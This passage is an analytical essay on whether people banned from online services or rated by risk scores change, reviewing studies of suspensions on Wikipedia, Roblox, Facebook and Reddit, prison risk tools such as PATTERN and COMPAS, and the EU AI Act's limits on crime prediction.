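A ban resembles prison in this one respect, because banned users can't break the rules of a service they can't enter. Suppose a service bans everyone in Ashford for five years. The persistent offenders have no chance to reveal themselves during that time, so all 400 are still in the group when the bans expire, and the hazard in the first year back is 21%. In Barton, the hazard after the same ban is 4% if people change simply by growing older, but still 21% if they change only by practising better behaviour on the service.

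Studies of people who lived freely for ten years therefore can't directly justify a ten-year ban. The ban may do better than the Ashford figure suggests if the person has spent the time on similar services, where they could have offended and didn't. But a company usually can't see that record. To estimate the risk of lifting its own bans, it would need to readmit some people and count how many break the rules again.

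## What suspended and banned users do next

Temporary suspensions provide some evidence of how people behave when a service lets them back in. Researchers have counted repeat offences after suspensions and similar penalties on Wikipedia, Roblox and Facebook. There is much less evidence about people who return from indefinite bans.

### Wikipedia editors after a first block

Wikipedia's volunteer administrators can temporarily block an editor from changing articles and from commenting almost anywhere on the site. Because people impose these blocks, they are not automated sanctions. Administrators record every block in a public log, and *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) used that log to follow 6,026 editors after their first temporary block.

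The editors had all been active for at least a month and had written at least eight comments. Administrators had blocked them for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or "edit warring" (repeatedly undoing other people's changes). These conditions left out most spammers and vandals, who have little reason to reform. The median temporary block on Wikipedia lasts one day.

Within six months, 38.5% of the editors had received another block and 30% had stopped taking part in discussions. According to the paper's introduction, only 18% offended again, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's results. Just over half of the editors eventually received a second block, and half of those received it within 32 days, which would mean that about 26% of all the editors had been blocked again after one month.

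The remaining 61.5% may not all have reformed, because an editor who leaves can't receive another block. Some of those who left may have received a second block first, so the share who stayed and received no further block for six months is between 31.5% and 61.5%. Repeat offences came early, as they do in arrest records. Of the editors who received another block within six months, 40% received it in the first week.

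Editors blocked for longer than a day reoffended just as much as those with shorter blocks, but more of them left within a month (30%, compared with 24%). Administrators choose the length of a block, and presumably give longer ones to people who behaved worse. Those editors' higher starting risk of reoffending could hide any deterrent effect of longer blocks.

Blocked editors can still write on their own talk page, where they can ask an administrator to end the block early. Those who apologised there were less likely to be blocked again, and those who challenged administrators with hostile questions were more likely to be. Administrators shortened the block for about 15% of editors, typically by 22 hours, and those editors reoffended significantly less.

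Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that people follow rules more readily when they feel the system has treated them fairly. Administrators may also have shortened the blocks of people who would have behaved well anyway, since Wikipedia's policy favours editors who admit fault and argue convincingly that they will not repeat it. A few blocked editors may have done nothing wrong, although the policy describes mistaken blocks as extremely rare.

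If administrators were picking the right people, then a reviewer can learn something from what a person writes, which is mildly encouraging for periodic review. But an insincere apology on Wikipedia shortens a block by less than a day, and people have far more reason to fake one that would end a lifetime ban.

The researchers matched editors to make their comparisons fairer. People who comment more have more chances to break a rule, so for each editor with a second block, the researchers counted the comments that editor wrote, changed or deleted between the two blocks. They then paired that editor with one who had been at least as active after a first block but had not received another. To study departures, they paired each editor who left during a block with one whose first block came at about the same time but who stayed for at least six more months.

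In these pairs, the repeat offenders had been more active before their first block, and they received comments from a smaller group of people. This may reflect long-running arguments with the same few editors.

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Two editors with equally long comment histories may still differ in temper, and nobody assigned blocks, apologies or early releases at random, so the results are correlations. The results also exclude any offence that administrators did not notice or chose not to punish.

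It was also hard to predict what a particular editor would do. A model based on editors' time on Wikipedia and activity patterns correctly picked out long-term repeat offenders 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil advise against using the model to moderate anyone.

### Longer suspensions on Roblox

Roblox, a platform where people play games built by other users, has tested suspension lengths by assigning them at random, so that worse offenders weren't more likely to get longer ones. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two experiments from July and August 2024, when all three researchers worked for the company.

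The first experiment involved 511,304 users who had committed their first violation in a month. Half were suspended for one hour and half for one day. The second involved 262,745 users on their second violation in a month, who were suspended for either one day or three. Users had reported all of these violations, and software and human moderators had reviewed them. Roblox left out children under 13 and the most serious offences.

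Longer suspensions reduced reoffending slightly in both experiments. In the first, 38.6% of users suspended for one hour had broken a rule again three weeks after the suspension began, compared with 37.4% of those suspended for one day. In the second, the figures were 63.0% after a one-day suspension and 60.1% after a three-day one.

Even this may overstate how much the longer suspensions deterred people. The three weeks started when the suspension did, so users with a longer suspension had less time to reoffend. Between days 14 and 21, the share of one-hour users who had reoffended rose by about 1.1 percentage points a day. If the longer suspension had only delayed reoffending by a day, the gap would have been about 1.1 points, and the actual gap was 1.2. In the second experiment, a two-day delay would account for about 2.6 points of the 2.9-point gap.

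This calculation is rough and assumes that suspended users stayed away, but many apparently did not. After the shorter suspension ended and while the longer one was still running, the longer one reduced reoffending by only about a third in the first experiment and a quarter in the second, probably because people switched to other accounts. The longer suspension therefore delayed less reoffending than the calculation assumes, so deterrence could explain more of the gap.

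Roblox also divided the users in the first experiment by how many violations they had ever committed:

| Earlier violations | Reoffended after a 1-hour suspension | Reoffended after a 1-day suspension | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.8% | 11.2% | 1.6 points |
| 1 to 4 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 1.9 points |
| 5 or more | 41.5% | 39.7% | 1.8 points |

These percentages count reoffenses only up to the end of the 26-day experiment. People whom Roblox suspended near the end had little time to reoffend, so the percentages are lower than they would be if everyone had been followed for a full three weeks.

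When users were suspended for a day instead of an hour, 16 to 19 fewer per 1,000 reoffended, both among first-time offenders and among those with five or more earlier violations. Gleason and colleagues conclude that longer suspensions work best on first-time offenders, because their reoffending fell by 12.6%, compared with 4.4% for the other group. That percentage is larger because first-time offenders reoffended at a much lower rate to begin with. A platform that wants to prevent as many violations as possible therefore has little reason to reserve longer suspensions for first-time offenders.

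A user's history mattered far more than the length of the suspension. People with at least five earlier violations were more than three times as likely to reoffend as people with none. Even so, most people with five or more did not reoffend during the experiment.

The total time people spent on Roblox did not change significantly in either experiment, although first-time offenders played about 5% less after the longer suspension. Roblox has used the findings in its suspension policies, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*.

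### Comments that Facebook deleted

Roblox compared shorter penalties with longer ones. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied whether penalising someone on Facebook has any effect at all. It examined 412 million comments that American adults posted in English between June and August 2022, and focused on a classifier for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. If a comment scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author.

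A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is much like one that scores just below it, so if the users who wrote them behave differently afterwards, the deletion is probably the reason. But Facebook also deleted some comments below the threshold, for example after users reported them, and left up some above it. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of deletion by dividing the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion.

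If crossing the threshold makes deletion 50 percentage points more likely, and people just above it later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than people just below it, the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.06 divided by 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations. Statisticians call this method a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

Users with no recent violations received only the warning. Over the next week, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer comments per person from this group than from similar users just below the deletion threshold, who averaged 0.23. Deletion therefore cut later violations roughly in half. After four weeks, the total reduction was 0.19 comments per person.

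In the first week, these users also wrote about 4.6 fewer comments than people just below the threshold, who averaged 13. Over four weeks, the reduction was no longer detectable. These users seem to have gone back to posting as much as before while breaking the rules less often.

Users who already had one recent violation also lost the ability to post for a day, and the study excluded that day from the follow-up period. They had 0.11 fewer violations over the next week and 0.28 fewer over four weeks. This group was smaller, so the estimates are less certain, and the three-week result was not statistically significant. The study also can't separate the effect of the suspension from that of the deletion.

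Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on what its author did next. Deletion came with a warning, so perhaps people need to know about a penalty before it can change their behaviour. The comments near the hiding threshold were also milder.

Deleting one comment also led to about 0.9 fewer violations by other participants in threads with no more than 20 comments. In a separate experiment on Twitter, *Short of Suspension*, researchers warned people who used hateful language that they could lose their accounts, as someone they followed just had. A single warning reduced the share of their tweets containing hateful language by up to 10%.

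The Facebook results apply only to borderline comments, and someone who posts an obvious threat may react differently. The study also relied on Facebook's own enforcement to count later violations, so a user who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have reformed.

Violations can also fall because people leave. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Kocielnik, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that moderation in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II* reduced disruptive behaviour and also discouraged disruptive players from taking part. A company that counts only repeat violations would record a success whether a player quit or stayed and behaved better, but only the player who stayed and behaved better has reformed.

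People sometimes post more after a suspension, but their posts are worse. Purdue University's *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026) describes a study of 34,258 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In the six weeks after a first temporary ban, users posted about 12.7 more answers than the researchers would have expected without the ban. The answers were shorter, more negative and less relevant to the question.

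Users with badges or highlighted answers on Zhihu reacted in the opposite way, posting less and writing better answers. The researchers suggest that these users may have felt more loyal to the site, but people who earn badges probably differ from other users in many ways. Writing a poor answer doesn't break the rules, so the Zhihu findings are compatible with the fall in rule-breaking on Facebook.

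### When Reddit closed whole communities

Reddit sometimes closes a community, known as a subreddit, but lets its members keep their accounts, so researchers can still see how they behave on the rest of the site. In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits at once for promoting hate. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,828 regular members of 15 of the largest ones and used software to score how toxic each comment was, from 0 to 1.

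In the seven months after the closure, 15.6% of these members posted nothing on Reddit. They had been somewhat more toxic than the members who stayed. Toxicity fell by an average of 6.57% among those who stayed, but for about 5% of users it rose by more than 0.1, which is over 70% of the typical member's score before the ban.

The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this the ban caused. The closures came soon after the George Floyd protests began and a few months before a US presidential election, either of which could have changed how people wrote. Individual scores also fluctuate, so some members would have become much more toxic in those months anyway. Some would also have stopped using Reddit without the ban.

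Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, compared members of the closed subreddits with users on the rest of Reddit, before and after the same ban. The most active members wrote about 10% more comments elsewhere on the site and used about 20% fewer slurs. They also used fewer slurs relative to other people in the same discussions, so the drop was not simply the result of moving to more polite forums.

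Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no evidence that the ban drove members off Reddit, which suggests much of the 15.6% was normal turnover. Their comparison group makes their estimate of the average effect more convincing. But an average can fall while a minority gets worse, so their result doesn't rule out the hostile reactions Cima and colleagues describe.

Some people may become more hostile because of where they go next. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2022) studied r/The_Donald, r/GenderCritical and r/Incels, three subreddits that Reddit banned. After each ban, many members moved to a fringe site with looser rules. The study matched each person who used the same username on Reddit and the fringe site with a member who seemed to have stayed only on Reddit and who was similar in earlier toxicity, activity, position in the community and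 other characteristics.

After the bans, former members became more toxic on Reddit whether or not they had also joined a fringe site, but the increase was larger among those who had. The extra increase was 23% for r/The_Donald, 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for r/Incels. Among r/The_Donald's former members, the gap widened by about 2% a week, and people who posted more on the fringe site were more toxic on Reddit. A separate test found no steady widening for r/Incels, possibly because its members still had a similar subreddit.

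Russo and colleagues interpret this as hostility spreading from the fringe sites back to Reddit. That is plausible, but people chose whether to join those sites. Someone who was already becoming angrier might have joined for that reason, and matching users on their behaviour before the ban would not reveal that.

If the fringe sites did make people more hostile, a company that bans someone for five years may be sending them to a place where their behaviour gets worse. That would weaken the assumption that a long enough ban makes a person safe to readmit, but it would also be a reason against long bans.

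Some people may instead seek support for leaving a fringe movement. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) looked at r/exredpill, a support forum for people leaving the "manosphere", a group of online communities hostile to feminism. The forum had 174.3% more newcomers than expected after Reddit banned r/Braincels, and 31.7% more after it banned r/MGTOW. These increases do not show whether the newcomers stayed or changed their views.

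Outside researchers can sometimes follow people to other sites after a ban. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) is a dataset of how users behaved before and after moderation on Reddit. It includes some people's later posts on Voat, a similar site where they rebuilt their communities. Many kept their usernames, so researchers can compare the same person on both sites, but this works only for people who want others to recognise them.

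### Accounts that came back

Kapoor, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *I'll be back*, studied accounts that returned to Twitter, now X. They began with 56,927 accounts that had tweeted about India's 2019 election and that Twitter had suspended by the end of June that year. By early October, 1,626 of them, or about 3%, were active again.

Kapoor and colleagues analysed the 688 returning accounts that had tweeted both before and after the suspension. These accounts posted about 54% fewer tweets a day after they came back, while a comparison group of ordinary accounts posted slightly more. The emotions and sentiment in the returning accounts' English-language tweets barely changed. The researchers see the drop in volume as a sign of less spam-like behaviour.

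This is weak evidence of reform. The study did not count rule violations, and someone can send just as many threats while tweeting half as much. It also grouped temporary suspensions that had expired together with suspensions that Twitter reversed because they were mistakes. Mistakes may have been common, because the restored accounts looked more like ordinary accounts than like the ones that stayed suspended. For example, nearly half of the suspended accounts were created in the two months around the start of the election, compared with 11.5% of the restored accounts and 7.9% of the ordinary ones.

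In November 2022, Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, announced a much larger return of suspended users. *Musk says granting 'amnesty' to suspended Twitter accounts* (Associated Press, 2022) reports that he had asked users whether to restore suspended accounts that had not "broken the law or engaged in egregious spam", and 72% voted yes. People did not have to show that they had changed, so the amnesty could have provided useful evidence about what happens when a service lifts bans without individual reviews.

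*Extremists and Conspiracy Theorists Reemerge on Twitter*, published by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, lists prominent people with a history of hateful or misleading posts who returned to the platform or became more active on it. The list shows that the amnesty readmitted some people who worried ADL, but not how many returning users broke the rules again, because ADL chose its examples for their notoriety. Twitter was also changing its policies at the time, so even a full count of new suspensions would be hard to compare with counts from earlier years.

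A permanent ban may also affect how other users see the banned person. *Punishment and Its Discontents* (Kou, 2022), a study of permanent bans in the online game *League of Legends*, argues that the bans help create a stereotype of the most toxic player rather than turning players into well-behaved members of the community. If so, a player who reformed and returned might still find that others expected the worst.

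None of these studies measures how often people reoffend after a service lifts a permanent ban. The Roblox experiments come closest to showing how the length of a penalty affects behaviour, but their longest suspension was three days. The same small differences may not apply to bans of one year and ten years, which give people time to grow up, find other communities or lose interest.

A service could test whether longer bans reduce reoffending by randomly assigning bans of different lengths for the same kind of violation, excluding cases where an early return would be too dangerous. To detect a fall in reoffending from 30% after a one-year ban to 25% after a three-year ban, it would need about 1,250 returning users in each group by the usual statistical standards. A large platform could easily find that many, but it would have to wait more than three years for an answer.

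It would also have to start with more than 1,250 people in each group, because many would never return. If the longer ban discouraged more people from coming back, those who did return might be unusually committed to the service, and their lower reoffending rate would not show that the extra two years had changed anyone. The service would need to report how many people came back and how many of them reoffended.

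## Whether a risk score can register change

A company or prison that wants to let people back selectively, instead of after a fixed wait, needs an estimate of each person's risk today. Many would use a risk score. But a score can only identify people who have changed if some of its inputs change when they do, and if those inputs have enough weight to alter the decision.

### Static and dynamic factors

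A *static factor* is an input that the person cannot change, such as age at first arrest. A *dynamic factor* can change with the person's conduct, such as courses completed or recent complaints. Some inputs fit neither description well. Current age increases every year regardless of conduct, and the number of past convictions can rise but not normally fall.

Suppose a ride-hailing company scores banned drivers who apply to return. It readmits anyone it rates low risk, which means five points or fewer. The factors and points are invented:

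| Factor | Kind | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First ban came before age 25 | Static | 3 |
| More than one past ban | Static | 4 |
| Complaints in the past year, in any job | Dynamic | 0 to 4 |
| Safety course | Dynamic | 0 if completed, 2 if not |

A driver with both static factors, many recent complaints and no course has 13 points. He takes the course and goes a year without a complaint, and his score falls to 7. He needs 5 or fewer to return, but he has nothing left to improve, so the company will still turn him down when he is 60. If a driver with only one past ban made the same effort, his score would fall from 9 to 3 and he could return.

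The company could keep both static factors and still make it possible for the first driver to return, either by raising the cut-off to 7 or by letting the points for past bans lapse after some years. Whether a score leaves room for change therefore depends on its weights and cut-off as well as its inputs.

*Reprogramming Recidivism* (Cyphert, 2020), a law review article, traces how static factors came to matter so much. The statistical tools of the 1970s relied mainly on criminal history because prisons already had it on file. Researchers soon began adding dynamic factors, such as employment and family relationships, partly so that staff could see what help a prisoner needed. But static factors are still easy to collect and hard to fake, and a long criminal record predicts reoffending.

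### Fixed predictions

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise way to identify people in the first driver's position. It represents a person's data as a list of numbers, *x*, and the model *f* outputs 1 for the result the person wants and 0 otherwise.

- An *action*, *a*, changes the person's data from *x* to *x + a*.
- The *action set*, *A(x)*, contains every action open to that person, including doing nothing. It respects limits such as the fact that age can only rise.
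- The *reachable set* contains all the data the person could end up with, meaning every *x + a* for an action in *A(x)*.
- The person has *recourse* if *f(x + a) = 1* for at least one action, and a *fixed prediction* if *f(x + a) = 0* for all of them.

The first driver can have anything from 0 to 4 points for complaints, and either 0 or 2 for the course. That makes ten possible combinations, with totals from 7 to 13. None of these totals is low risk, so the prediction for him cannot change.

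Even the most accurate model can make predictions that people cannot change. Kothari and colleagues imagine 150 loan applicants described by two facts, whether they have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both facts can change from no to yes but never back. Most people repay in three of the four groups, but among older repeat applicants, 27 default and 15 repay. The most accurate model therefore predicts default for that whole group, and all 42 are refused loans, including the 15 who would have repaid. None of them can change the prediction, because they can't become younger or turn into first-time applicants.

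A developer who checks only the people in the training data can miss fixed predictions that will affect later applicants. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, instead search for a *confined region*, a range of characteristics within which everyone has a fixed prediction. Their method works on linear models, which add up weighted inputs as a points score does. It uses Farkas' lemma, by which any set of linear inequalities with no solution can be combined into a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. The contradiction proves that no permitted action would change the prediction, whereas a search that finds no action might have missed one.

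In data on home-equity credit, checking only the people in the training data suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups the researchers examined, but the true figure was 54.2%.

The researchers also found that 22.2% of individual predictions were fixed in the home-equity data, 7.4% in a second credit dataset and 55.3% in a dataset for detecting bots on Twitter. They trained the models themselves, so the figures don't show how many applicants real lenders shut out.

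Lawless and colleagues then examined a real score, Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. It uses 37 inputs, including age and sex, and rates a person low risk if they have fewer than five points. They held only age and sex fixed and treated criminal history as freely changeable, as though people could erase their convictions. Even so, they found two groups, defined by age and sex, that the tool can never rate low risk. One of these groups is men aged 21 to 25.

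A 23-year-old man with the best possible record therefore still scores at least five. Young men reoffend more often than average, so the score may be reasonably accurate for the group, but it gives no member a way to show that he is an exception. The 23-year-old will leave the group at 26, but that doesn't help him if a judge sentences him at 23 and nobody scores him again.

### When a score should not move

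Both papers point out that a moderation system may need fixed predictions. Someone who posts a slur shouldn't be able to get it past a classifier by replacing a letter with a digit, and a bot's owner shouldn't be able to make it pass for a person by adding a profile picture. The high share of fixed predictions in the Twitter data could be a strength if the accounts really are bots, but a person wrongly labelled as a bot would also be unable to change the label.

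A service can keep its judgement of a post permanently and still revise its judgement of the person who wrote it. To do that well, it has to distinguish people who have improved from people who are gaming the score.

Improvement makes the predicted harm less likely, whereas gaming the score changes only the data. A borrower who pays off a debt is better able to repay the next loan, but one who moves the debt somewhere the lender can't see is no safer to lend to. The same input can reflect either, since a driver recorded as completing a safety course may have learned from it or may have left the video playing in an empty room.

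The audit that Kothari and colleagues propose can test for both problems if a developer runs it twice. The first run would allow only actions that make the person safer, and would identify people who are unfairly shut out because they have no recourse. The second would allow only superficial changes, so any recourse it found would be a loophole. Deciding which actions belong in which run is hard because it requires knowing what causes the harm, and a model can predict harm well without revealing its causes.

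People can't game static factors because they can't change them. A company that worries mainly about manipulation therefore has a reason to rely on these factors, but doing so disadvantages people who have reformed.

### PATTERN, the US federal prison score

The First Step Act, a US law from 2018, required the Attorney General to create a system that rates each federal prisoner's risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high. The system must reassess prisoners periodically, using factors that include dynamic "indicators of progress, and of regression". Prisoners at every level must also have "a meaningful opportunity to reduce their classification". The resulting tool is called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs).

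A prisoner's risk level affects how soon he can leave prison. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains the rules. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk. They can use the credits to move earlier to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release. Prisoners at medium or high risk have to petition the warden before using theirs.

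PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, and for reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A prisoner must be at low or minimum risk on both scales for their sex to count as lower risk. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) publishes the points. These are the ones for men on the general scale, where a low-risk score is 6 to 39:

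| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 |
| Current age | 0 (over 60) to 35 (under 26) |
| Past escapes | 0 to 9 |
| Past violence | 0 to 7 |
| Violent current offence | 0 or 5 |
| Sex offence | 0 or 2 |
| Misconduct in prison | 0 to 9 |
| Refusing to make required payments, such as restitution | 0 or 2 |
| Courses completed | 0 to −12 |
| Drug treatment completed, or not needed | 0 to −6 |
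| High school diploma or equivalent | 0 to −2 |
| Work programmes completed | 0 to −2 |

A 35-year-old man with the longest category of criminal history, a violent current offence and a drug problem, but no misconduct, escapes or earlier violence, would start with 66 points, which is high risk. If he earned a diploma and completed residential drug treatment, 11 courses and two work programmes, his score would fall by 20 points to 46, which is medium risk.

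He can't reach low risk until he is 41, when his points for age fall by seven. If he had completed everything, he would then have exactly 39 points. If his sentence ends before he turns 41, his prediction stays the same throughout it.

By the same calculation, even a man with the worst record could reach low risk on both scales after age 60, if he had avoided misconduct for ten years and serious violence for more than 15, and had completed every programme that counts. The points therefore do not exclude any man from low risk for life, but few prisoners will serve long enough to benefit from that.

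### How prisoners' scores changed

According to GAO, the latest validation of PATTERN as of January 2026 was the one the National Institute of Justice published in August 2024. It covers 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019, before PATTERN came into use. The researchers used prison records to calculate the scores these people would have had, and checked whether each person was arrested again or returned to federal prison within three years.

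They measured accuracy with the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss would give 0.5. On the general scale for men, the AUC was 0.739 for the first score in prison and 0.775 for the last one before release. The last score was probably more accurate partly because it was more recent, but reassessment is meant to provide a more recent score. The men's records had changed in ways that helped to predict what they did next.

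Within three years, 9.6% of the men at minimum risk had reoffended, compared with 31.4% at low, 58.9% at medium and 77.5% at high risk.

Most people who had at least two assessments stayed at the same level, but many more moved down than up. The table uses the general scales and counts reoffending within three years:

| Last level compared with first | Share of men | Men who reoffended | Share of women | Women who reoffended |
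| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 30.5% | 35.5% | 29.2% | 22.7% |
| Same | 66.5% | 47.4% | 67.3% | 29.1% |
| Higher | 3.0% | 64.8% | 3.5% | 55.9% |

These groups started from different levels, so the table alone can't show how much a change in score matters. The researchers therefore also compared people with the same first score. Each one-point rise in a man's general score after that was associated with about 6% higher odds of reoffending. At that rate, a man whose score fell by ten points had odds about 44% lower than a man with the same first score whose score didn't change.

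Men's general scores fell by 7.5 points on average, and ageing accounted for 2.4 of those points (32%). It accounted for 47% of the fall in men's violent scores, but only 17% and 7% of the falls on the two scales for women. Part of the remaining fall also required no effort, because the points for past violence and for some past escapes shrink with time.

The validation does not show that the courses made anyone safer, because the prisoners who signed up may have been the ones already determined to change. This matters little for prediction as long as the same kind of people keep signing up. But the prisoners in this study finished their courses before PATTERN gave points for them. Now that points can bring an earlier release, more people may enrol for that reason alone, and a completed course may predict less. The next validation was due to be the first to include people who had PATTERN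 scores while still in prison.

### Do static factors dominate?

Cyphert argues that PATTERN gives dynamic factors too little weight. In the current version for men, criminal history and age can together add 75 points, while courses, drug treatment, a diploma and work programmes can remove at most 20. GAO counts four static factors and eleven dynamic ones, but Cyphert would not call past violence, past escapes or misconduct dynamic, because after the first assessment a prisoner's conduct can only worsen the score on them.

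Cyphert's main example compares two earlier versions of the tool. A 23-year-old man began with 50 points and could remove 19, which would leave him at 31, a low-risk score. In the 2020 revision he began with 51 and could remove 20, so his best score was still 31. But the Justice Department had lowered the cut-off and 31 now counted as medium, so he could no longer reach low risk even though he had done nothing different. The department raised the cut-off for men in 2022.

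Frank Delorenzo, a federal prisoner serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery, took this criticism to court without a lawyer. His general score had fallen from 68 to 55 in a year, but he was still classed as high risk. He calculated that even if he took every available programme, he would reach only medium risk before his release. He argued that PATTERN relied too heavily on static factors and denied him the meaningful opportunity the law requires.

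Judge Ballou (2025) dismissed *Delorenzo v. Nunley*. He accepted that Delorenzo might not be in prison long enough to reach low risk, but noted that Delorenzo was one point from medium. He held that the Act promises a meaningful opportunity to reduce a classification, not a sentence. He also read the word "including" to mean that the tool may use static factors alongside dynamic ones and need not rely mainly on the latter. Other courts had agreed on that point.

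That reading of the text is reasonable, but it makes the promise much less valuable. A prisoner can move from high to medium and still need the warden's permission to use his credits. On Ballou's reading, a tool can comply with the Act even if the prediction that matters most to a prisoner cannot change. The federal appeals court for the region had not yet ruled on what "meaningful" requires.

Prisoners also can't always take the steps that would lower their scores. According to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), only designated programmes can reduce a score. GAO found that 10 of the Bureau's 48 programmes for reducing reoffending could do this, as could one of its 73 other activities. The National Institute of Justice's scoring guide lists adult continuing education, which the Bureau does not class as a programme for reducing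 reoffending, but omits anger management, which the Bureau does. A prisoner who learned to control his temper in such a course might therefore become safer without lowering his score.

GAO also found that over 23% of prisoners completed no programme or activity between 2022 and 2024, although some had arrived partway through. Of the 16 prisoners whose files it reviewed, ten had waited more than two years for at least one programme. Officials said some programmes are meant for people close to release, and staff described shortages of teachers and classrooms. A realistic action set would leave out any course that a prisoner can't get into before his sentence ends, and more predictions would then turn out to be fixed.

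Errors that differ by race make a lower risk category harder for some people to reach. The National Institute of Justice reported that Black men were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score. A Black man therefore has to lower his score further than a white man with the same real risk. Compared with white men, the tool underestimated risk for Native American men, and also for Black men on the violent scale.

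### COMPAS and accuracy at a single moment

The best-known dispute over a recidivism score offers little evidence about whether scores register change. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both sides compared a single score for each defendant with what happened over the next two years, so neither tested whether the score would fall if the defendant changed.

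In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a simple model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Good conduct cannot change a defendant's age or reduce the number of previous convictions. A court that chose a tool for its accuracy alone could therefore end up with one in which a person rated high risk could lower that rating only by growing older.

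But soon after an arrest, a court has little new conduct to consider. The higher accuracy of PATTERN's last scores suggests that a static model would lose more accuracy over time, because it could not use new evidence about the person. RAND's reset principle would partly address this by recalculating risk on the day of a background check and counting the years without a conviction. Credit scores also allow for time, because old missed payments eventually drop out of them.

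### Scores that help to cause the outcome

*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2024) argues that risk assessment tools may cause some of the reoffending they predict. A high score can lead a judge to detain a defendant or impose a longer sentence. The defendant may then lose a job, a home or contact with family and become more likely to offend after release, and a new offence appears to confirm the score.

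An invented example shows why ordinary validation can't detect this. Suppose 2,000 defendants each have a 30% chance of reoffending if they remain free. A tool picks 1,000 of them at random and labels them high risk. Judges detain those people, many lose their jobs, and their chance of reoffending after release rises to 45%. In a later study, 450 of the high-risk group have reoffended, compared with 300 of the others. The tool's AUC is 0.58, which is better than chance, even though it assigned the labels at random.

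A high score can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. If it gets someone effective drug treatment, the person may stay out of trouble and make the score look wrong. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen therefore want developers and users to explain how a tool interacts with the courts, prisons and communities around it, as well as how it calculates a score.

The size of the effect in practice remains uncertain. The New York background-check study supports part of the mechanism, since men the state cleared to work had fewer later arrests than similar men it turned down. PATTERN scores can't have influenced the people in the 2024 validation, because nobody calculated the scores until after those people left prison. However, prisons had already used many of the same facts to decide how securely to hold these people. In later groups, PATTERN may also affect how long people stay in prison, so a study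 that simply compares scores with outcomes will be harder to interpret.

A company that bans people because of a risk score never learns whether the score was right. But if losing the income pushes a banned driver into fraud elsewhere, other companies may treat the fraud as proof that the score was right.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's *AI Act* (2024) has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. The Act's introductory recitals give nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot justify such a prediction on their own.

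The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. Police and similar authorities may still use tools that assess the risk of reoffending if those tools rely on more than profiling. The Act classes such tools as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The ban also exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

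It applies only to predictions of crime, so it does not cover a platform that scores users for spam or rudeness, or a lender that predicts missed payments. According to the recitals, it also does not cover systems that use suspicious transactions to look for financial fraud by companies. A simple points table may not count as an AI system if people wrote all its rules by hand.

Article 5(1)(d) does not require predictions to reflect changes in a person. A European probation service could meet the requirements for high-risk systems with a tool that relied heavily on old convictions, even if some people could never reach its lowest risk category.

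## The case for permanent exclusion

Some bans protect a particular person from someone who has threatened her. If the service lifts such a ban too early, she bears the consequences, so her safety is a strong reason to make the ban permanent. The Oversight Board's ruling of 4 June 2026, on an Instagram account that put a bullseye over a journalist's face, is a good test of this argument.

### A threat to one person

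The journalist told the Oversight Board that the account's owner had a history of violence, had stalked her offline and had harassed her through several accounts. She said his posts also led his followers to threaten her, and that she had taken security measures that restricted her work and private life. The Board judged the threats credible but withheld some details to protect her.

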